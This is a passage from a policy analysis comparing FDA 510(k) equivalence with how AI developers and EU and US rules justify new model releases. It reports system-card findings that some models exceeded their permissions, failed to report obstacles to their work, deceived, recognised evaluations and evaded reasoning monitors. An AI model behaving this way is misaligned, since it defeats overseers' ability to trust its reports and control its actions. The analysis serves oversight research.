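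Testers would examine "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not just the general-purpose model inside it. This makes sense because a company can change a model's behaviour considerably with its own instructions, reference documents and filters. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, benchmark results for the model alone are unlikely to show that the medical product is competent.

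A competency test would address the main weakness of equivalence, because it would measure what a device can do instead of how closely it resembles an older one. The choice of comparison would still matter. The FDA asks whether it should sometimes judge a device against the care patients would otherwise get. That may be a long wait or no care at all, so a chatbot could do better than the alternative and still be worse than a nurse.

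It is also unclear how the tests would fit into existing law. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how its risk levels relate to Classes I to III or how much evidence each level would require. The FDA also left open whether it would need new powers from Congress. Unless the law changes, a device could do well on every test and still need a predicate for 510(k) clearance.

The FDA may already have cleared some generative AI through that route. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, but Innolitics says that in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, a product whose language model operates under a clinician's supervision. The two sources may define a generative AI device differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the language model may talk to the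 patient without making the medical decision.

### Changes after the device is on sale

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before clearance if manufacturers monitored their devices more closely afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule and after any change to the underlying model, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for gradual declines in performance.

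Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a device in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy is paid by manufacturers that would save on early studies, but its argument has merit because the proposed monitoring would actively look for errors, whereas the FDA's accident database depends on people noticing and reporting them.

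Even so, monitoring can miss rare errors. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. If clinicians review 300 random conversations, they have a 74% chance of seeing no dangerous advice. They would need to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and patients would be acting on the advice in the meantime.

Updates by an outside supplier are even harder to control. Many medical companies will build their products on another firm's general-purpose model. Suppose a company tests a diabetes chatbot in January, gets it cleared, and changes nothing. In June the supplier updates the model, and the chatbot starts giving different answers about insulin. A change control plan is designed for changes that the manufacturer schedules and tests first. Here, patients could be using the new version before the manufacturer knows it exists.

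The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes some of the options. Depending on the change, a manufacturer might only have to document it, or might need the FDA's permission first. But a manufacturer has to know about an update before it can ask permission. A contract could require the supplier to give notice or to keep the tested version available. Innolitics has suggested repeating a performance test every night, which would catch a sudden change within a day if the test covered the affected answers.

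The paper also suggests a voluntary file in which a supplier would give the FDA confidential information about its model, including where its training data came from and how much notice the supplier promises to give of updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their own submissions without seeing its contents. The FDA recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A company that sells its model to millions of customers may not find it worthwhile to prepare a file for one maker of a diabetes chatbot.

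## Do AI developers justify new models by comparison with old ones?

Developers of general-purpose models largely decide for themselves when a new version is safe enough to release. They give their reasons in system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks, some of which are comparisons with existing models. A developer may treat a release as too small a change to need full testing, or rely on tests of another of its models. It may report that the new model behaves no worse than the last one, or argue that it adds little to what rivals already offer (an argument from marginal risk).

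### Too small a change to document

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson said there would not be one because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's fuller argument that the model "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model", where modalities are kinds of input or output, such as text or sound. OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3, another of its models.

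The FDA reasons similarly when it asks whether a new device raises different questions of safety from its predicate. But OpenAI published no safety report at launch that anyone could check, so it was more like a manufacturer that alters its own device and decides the change is too minor to need a 510(k).

The improvements OpenAI advertised in GPT-4.1 included building better web pages, and paid graders preferred its websites to those of the older GPT-4o 80% of the time. Demanding a new safety study for every improvement like this would be excessive, but a model can also get worse at things its developer isn't advertising. A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that it had scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of whether users can trick a model into breaking its rules, behind both o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. The poor score shows why a system card would have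 been useful, though it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was unsafe in ordinary use, because the model did much better, with 0.96, on tricks that people had written.

### When a developer has to test again

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have an unusually exact rule for comparing new models with old ones. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. This meant that its "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or that six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. A model below both limits needed no further testing, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order an assessment.

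This rule gave some protection against predicate creep, because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully tested, not the last one it had released. Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. Successive releases then have 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times the effective compute of the last tested model, so the fourth needs a full assessment. If Anthropic had compared each release with the previous one, the ratio would always have been 1.5, and no release would have reached the fourfold limit.

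Anthropic replaced this rule in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report covering all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days if it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic still compares new models with ones it has analysed, but the policy no longer sets a numerical threshold for "significantly".

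OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* moved in the same direction.

| Developer | Earlier trigger for testing | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025: fourfold effective compute or six months of improvements | 2026: regular reports, plus an analysis of any "significantly more capable" model |
| OpenAI | 2023: whenever effective compute more than doubles | 2025: every frontier model it plans to release, but smaller updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains |
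| Google DeepMind | 2024: sixfold effective compute or three months of fine-tuning | February 2025: its most powerful models regularly, plus any that might show an exceptional increase in capability |

The numerical rules had drawbacks. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The newer rules leave more room for judgement, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer has skipped a test it should have run.

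### Evidence borrowed from another model

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the report also argued that this assessment applied to future models "within a specified scope of applicability". Extending the assessment to future models in this way resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans for AI devices.

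In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the chance that a model could automate research and so contribute to a catastrophe. It found the risk very low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". In its original review of the report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this finding.

When a danger depends on ability, developers can reasonably infer that a weaker model is safe because a stronger one is. If Opus 4.6 can't do the work of a research team, a weaker model can't either. The inference is much less reliable for behaviour. OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as weaker than o3, but it did worse on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

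Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) used earlier models more cautiously. Anthropic wanted to show that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. One of the four supporting claims was that "experience with prior Anthropic models" made such misalignment unlikely. The others drew on experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training the models had received, and direct tests of the models. The report acknowledged as a limitation that the relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which would make experience with smaller models a poor guide to larger ones.

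Outside evaluators also rely on comparisons with earlier models, partly because they are running out of hard tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not find an upper limit to its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

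Twelve weeks later, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on "trends, and capabilities of previous models" and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR signed off on the final text. Knowing that a model is on trend helps an evaluator judge whether a surprise is likely, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because the trend may lead to dangerous capabilities.

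### No worse than the last model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI had built a new test after a security incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The test measures whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases.

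That looks like a real improvement, but the new model's true failure rate is still unknown. If the test had 100 cases, for example, zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. OpenAI specified that the older model was tested without production safeguards, but it's unclear from the comparison whether the new model was too. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

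When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, it reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which look for deception and other unwanted behaviour. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

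This is very close to a finding of substantial equivalence, and it depends on the tests being as informative for the new model as for the old one, which they may not have been. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

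Suppose an old model recognises 20% of its tests as tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 2% of the others. Its failure rate is 0.8 × 2% = 1.6%. A new model recognises 60% of its tests, also behaves well in those, and misbehaves in 4% of the others, so its failure rate is 0.4 × 4% = 1.6%. The two models have the same failure rate, even though the new one misbehaves twice as often when it doesn't recognise a test.

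These figures are invented, and a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. But the weakness is the same as in an insensitive non-inferiority trial.

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) called the decision a delay, while other outlets reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release.

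OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a model it had described as state-of-the-art, which is the best evidence against the idea that developers approve any model that looks like a modest update. It isn't clear whether the model failed a fixed standard or a comparison. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says it was more prone to deception than previous models, but a comparison could also have ruled it out for that reason, just as a device that is less safe than its predicate should fail the 510(k) test. To tell which standard applied, we would need to know what OpenAI would have done with a model exactly as deceptive as the one already on sale.

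Jackson approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Under 510(k), a regulator makes the final decision.

### What rivals already offer

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with open weights, in August 2025. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once people have downloaded them, the developer can't take them back. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI prepared for the possibility that someone would retrain gpt-oss to do harm, by retraining it themselves and trying to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

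The retrained gpt-oss model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below the "High" level of danger in its safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, it might slightly increase biological capabilities, but the researchers concluded that it "does not substantially advance the frontier". Both results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The comparison with o3 indirectly tests gpt-oss against a fixed threshold, the "High" level. The comparison with other open models considers only marginal risk, so it would have supported release even if those models were themselves dangerous.

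Developers have also written this kind of reasoning into their rules. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

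Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was stricter. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2026 Anthropic explained why it no longer makes such promises unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

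The 2026 policy therefore allows Anthropic to consider the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies partly on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Normally only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to approve it.

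Comparison with rivals can also raise the standard. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their overall efforts, and delay its own models until it can. It also promises a similar delay if it is clearly in the lead.

The marginal-risk argument is stronger when one model's risk replaces another's than when it adds to it. Someone who wants help with a weapon and can already download a model that provides it gains little from a second model of the same quality. But suppose two companies each use their own model to run important systems, and each model has a 1% chance a year of causing a serious accident by itself. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then almost 2%, because one company's unsafe model doesn't make the other's any less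 likely to fail.

Safeguards could also decline step by step. If a rival's safeguards fall from 10 to 5 on some scale of strength, a company that promises only to stay ahead could lower its own to 6. If the rival then drops to 3, the company could drop to 4. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and each step may look harmless compared with the one before.

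### How far six releases can go

In October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's reasons for rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in its August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as a best guess. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

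Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason will stop applying as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that METR's "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models had reached about 27 hours, on tasks that mostly involve software.

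If this trend continues, the time horizon after t months will be 2^(t/3.6) times as long as at the start. The table shows what would happen if a company at the 27-hour level released a new model every two months.

| Release | Months from start | Time horizon | Growth since last release | Growth since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 27 hours | – | – |
| 1st successor | 2 | 40 hours | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
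| 2nd successor | 4 | 58 hours | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 3rd successor | 6 | 86 hours | 1.5-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6th successor | 12 | 272 hours | 1.5-fold | 10-fold |

The sixth successor could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks, even though each model's time horizon would be at most about 1.5 times that of the one before. Releasing models more often would make each step smaller without changing the total growth. With monthly releases, each step would be only 1.2-fold, but the time horizon would still grow tenfold in a year.

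The time horizon is growing faster than complication rates drifted in the device example, and developers are trying to increase it. But it doesn't measure harm. A tenfold increase might make little difference to some dangers and take a model past a critical point for others. The trend may also slow.

Anthropic limits this drift by comparing each model with those it has already analysed. But its current policy allows up to six months between risk reports, and by then a new model's horizon could be about three times as long.

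### Tests against a fixed standard

Developers also use tests that don't depend on the previous model. OpenAI rates a model's cybersecurity capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

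OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach this level, and OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing it. OpenAI would have had to do this even if Astra had been only slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, before the release, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited early signs that Astra might reach this level as one reason the company was tightening its monitoring and security.

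Some of Anthropic's thresholds compare a model with a fixed point in the past. One covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. To judge what a team could do without the model, Anthropic imagines a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise as models improve. The baseline could rise more easily under its 2025 policy, where the test was whether attackers could gain a much greater ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools".

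A fixed threshold helps only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed it and the threshold does not move. Neither condition has been easy to meet for automated AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic could show that a model had crossed neither of its two thresholds for such research by showing that it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The best models now have time horizons above 20 hours, so that test is of little use for them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but acknowledged that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that set the thresholds.

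Under the current version, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI speeds up progress to twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. The company revised the second condition on 8 July 2026 to make clear that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

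METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. After reading a related METR report on Anthropic, Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the investigation. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

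The release of GPT-4.1 without a system card and the comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra therefore come closest to 510(k) reasoning, because the main reassurance in both cases was how little had changed. The marginal-risk argument is looser than 510(k), since a developer can use it even while admitting that existing models are dangerous. Borrowed test results are harder to classify. They are sound evidence when they show that a stronger model lacks an ability and the developer concludes that a weaker one lacks it too, but they are an argument from equivalence when the developer cites an older model's good behaviour as evidence that a newer, more capable model will behave well.

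The capability thresholds are absolute tests, with no real counterpart in 510(k). They determined how OpenAI had to protect GPT-6 Astra, regardless of what it had sold before. But an AI developer can revise its own thresholds when a model gets close to them, while a device manufacturer can't rewrite the FDA's test.

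## Do AI laws and codes accept equivalence as proof of safety?

The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models include a form of equivalence. A developer can skip some outside checks if it can show that a new model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. California's and New York's laws have no such exemption, but developers could make a similar argument about updates under them.

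The EU's rule is in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

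The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says the equivalence rule helps keep the Code focused on frontier models. The rule therefore has partly the same motive as 510(k), since fully assessing every model would take a lot of work.

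### The safe reference model

The Code's counterpart to a predicate is the "safe reference model". A model can qualify if its developer completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the chapter came out.

The second option resembles Congress's decision to accept devices sold before 28 May 1976 as predicates. When the chapter came out, its lead drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. All three could in principle serve as reference models without going through the Code's assessment.

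But the Code adds two conditions that make its baseline stricter than the American one. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and the developer must know enough about that model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers have this knowledge of their own models, and of any model whose weights and other necessary information they have. OpenAI would therefore struggle to cite a closed model from Google, whereas a clamp maker can cite a competitor's clamp using documents that merely identify it.

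The AI Office must have received the report on a fully assessed reference model, but it doesn't have to approve it. So a safe reference model may have passed only its developer's own review, while a predicate cleared through 510(k) has at least passed a regulator's.

### Three tests for a new model

A new model that passes the comparison is called a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer has to make the comparison separately for each systemic risk. Four of these risks apply to every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each one, the new model must pass three tests:

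- **Scenarios.** The developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about. If the reference model could only advise a hacker and the new one can carry out attacks by itself, the new model fails.
- **Benchmarks.** The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date tests of both its general abilities and the abilities relevant to that risk. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error, and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
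- **Known differences.** The developer must know of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The developer must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information. This margin should make the test harder to pass, unlike a non-inferiority margin.

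The Code doesn't say how wide the margin should be, but a rough calculation shows why it matters. Suppose the reference model and the new model each answer 60% of 400 hacking questions correctly. The standard error of the difference is

√[0.6 × 0.4 × (1/400 + 1/400)] ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points each way. The new model could really be 7 points better at hacking even though the scores are identical. To rule out any increase at this level of confidence, the developer would need the new model to score about 7 points lower. A larger benchmark would narrow the interval, and so might a question-by-question comparison of the two models.

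A developer that interprets "minor gains" broadly and requires only a small safety margin could therefore accept a model that a more cautious developer would reject, and both could claim to have followed the Code.

### A model that passes and a model that fails

The FAR.AI talk illustrates the rule with Anthropic's model family, which runs from largest to smallest as Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If a company can show that the largest model is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one, the smaller one is a natural candidate for the exemption.

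In the invented example below, a company fully assesses a large model, then releases a smaller one with the same safeguards, and later releases an improved successor to the large one. Each benchmark has 400 questions.

| Benchmark | Large model (reference) | Smaller model | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 70% | 61% | 78% |
| Biology | 55% | 43% | 55% |
| Hacking | 50% | 36% | 62% |

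The smaller model scores at least 9 points lower on every benchmark, which is more than chance could easily explain. If the company foresees no new kind of harm and knows of no weakness in the smaller model's safeguards, it can treat the model as similarly safe with respect to the risks of both biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The successor clearly fails for cyberattacks. It probably fails for biological weapons too, even though its biology score hasn't changed, because its general ability has risen by 8 points and the Code counts general ability for every risk. The company would have to argue that 8 points is a minor gain.

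This limit is the largest difference from 510(k). Intuitive could add instruments, specialties and force feedback to the da Vinci and still claim equivalence to its older robots. Under the Code, a developer can hardly ever use the exemption for a new flagship model, because flagships are meant to be more capable than earlier models. The limit also makes the 2025 baseline much less important than the 1976 one, because as models improve, fewer new ones will be as weak as those on sale in July 2025.

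The rule is less reliable for risks that depend on behaviour. The Code's benchmark test covers only abilities, so a weakness like GPT-4.1's poor score on the jailbreak test StrongReject would count only under the test for known differences. A developer that hasn't looked for a difference may not know of one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exemption as covering models "already proven comparably safe", which is too strong because not knowing of a difference doesn't prove that a model is comparably safe.

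### What the developer can skip

A developer with a similarly safe or safer model can skip four things:

- It doesn't need independent outside experts to evaluate the model for that risk before release.
- After release, it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk. This access would otherwise include the model's reasoning, where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards.
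- It doesn't have to update its report to the AI Office every six months, provided the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of that report. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

The developer must still assess the model's risks itself, monitor it after release, report serious incidents, and send the AI Office a report that justifies the claim of equivalence. So equivalence matters less than in 510(k), where it is the whole basis for allowing a device on the market. Under the Code, a developer may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance. For the four specified risks, it must define risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

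The weakness of all four exemptions is that they reduce outside scrutiny. If a developer wrongly decides that a model is similarly safe, outside evaluators would be among the people most likely to notice, but they may have no special access to the model and no published summary to read. The AI Office would receive the developer's justification, but perhaps not immediately, because a developer acting in good faith can send an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it can leave the detailed justification for equivalence to the full report.

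The chapter also uses a comparison for security. Under the Code, a developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This marginal-risk argument is fairly good, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the free model doesn't have to be safe, and the exemption covers more models each time someone releases a more capable free one.

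### Can exempt models form a chain?

Predicate creep requires a chain of comparisons. The Code doesn't directly address whether a similarly safe model can become a safe reference model, but the best reading is that it can't.

A model released after July 2025 can be a reference only if its developer has completed the full risk assessment. When a similarly safe model loses its exemption, the Code requires the developer to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that same assessment, which implies that the assessment was incomplete until then. The chapter's introduction also says to interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A chain of partial assessments would defeat that purpose.

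A developer could still argue that it has completed the full assessment if it has done everything the Code required of it, even if the Code excused it from hiring outside evaluators. The Code requires a full assessment before every model goes on the market and makes no general exception for similarly safe models.

The choice between these readings could matter. If a developer treats a gain of 2 points on a benchmark as minor and each exempt model can serve as the next reference, five models in a row could gain a total of 10 points without any outside evaluation. The AI Office could remove the doubt by stating that exempt models can't be references.

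### When the reference model turns out to be unsafe

A safe reference model can lose its status, for example if researchers discover that it gives much more help with weapons than its developer believed. The developer then has six months either to find another suitable reference for the models that relied on the old one or to meet all the duties the developer had skipped.

The American device rule has no equivalent provision, so devices cleared based on a recalled predicate stay on the market unless the FDA takes separate action. The table compares the two systems.

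| | 510(k) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest baseline | Devices sold before 28 May 1976 | Models on the market before 10 July 2025 |
| Can the new product do more? | Yes, if it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness | Only slightly, and without a material increase in risk |
| Who decides? | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which sends its reasons to the AI Office |
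| What does equivalence give? | Permission to sell | Relief from some outside checks and reporting |
| Can the new product be the next baseline? | Yes | Probably not, unless it completes the full assessment |
| What if the baseline fails? | Usually nothing happens to later devices | The developer has six months to find a new baseline or meet the full duties |

The Code's rules are stricter in almost every row, but it leaves the decision to the company that benefits from it. Six months is also a long time for AI, since a company that releases a new model every two months could replace the affected model before the deadline and never do the missing evaluation. The Code partly covers this gap by requiring a developer to update its report within a "reasonable" time if its case for acceptable risk has been seriously undermined.

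### Use and enforcement of the exemption

Since August 2025, developers have been able to copy a template for using the exemption from METR's (2025) sample safety framework, which includes a section on similarly safe or safer models. Outsiders can't easily tell which companies have relied on the exemption for a particular model, because companies must explain their use of it to the AI Office but not to the public, and the exemption removes the duty to publish a summary.

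The Commission is better placed to check. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk expected the AI Office to enforce the duties gradually and prioritize some areas. Claims of equivalence may not be among them, since they mostly concern weaker models.

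### When does an update count as a new model?

A developer may also avoid a new assessment by treating a release as an update to an old model. The EU, California and New York each deal with this differently.

In guidelines issued alongside the Code, the Commission treats everything a developer builds on the same large pre-training run (the first and usually longest stage of training) as one model. This definition alone could let developers improve a model for years under its original assessment, but the Code requires a new full assessment before they release any deliberate change that seriously undermines their earlier case for acceptable risk. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Because developers check each change against their existing safety case, several small changes can together trigger an assessment even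 if none would alone.

The guidelines have a different rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company generally becomes responsible as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Computation is a simple measure of the work that went into a change but a poor guide to its danger, because someone can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of that amount.

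California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

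The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides what qualifies. A developer that compares each version with the previous one, rather than with the last one it reported on, might never have to report on a long series of small updates. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. How officials respond to weak definitions of a substantial change could be one of those choices.

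SB 53 would have made it harder for OpenAI to justify releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model". The law classifies models by how much computation went into them, so a model can count as frontier even if its developer already sells a better one.

SB 53 also restricts the marginal-risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people could already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a rival's chatbot that gives them out.

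New York's lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both states set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The question of when small changes add up to a substantial one is likely to arise in New York too.

### Federal review in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary federal review of the most capable models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs officials to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered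 model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance.

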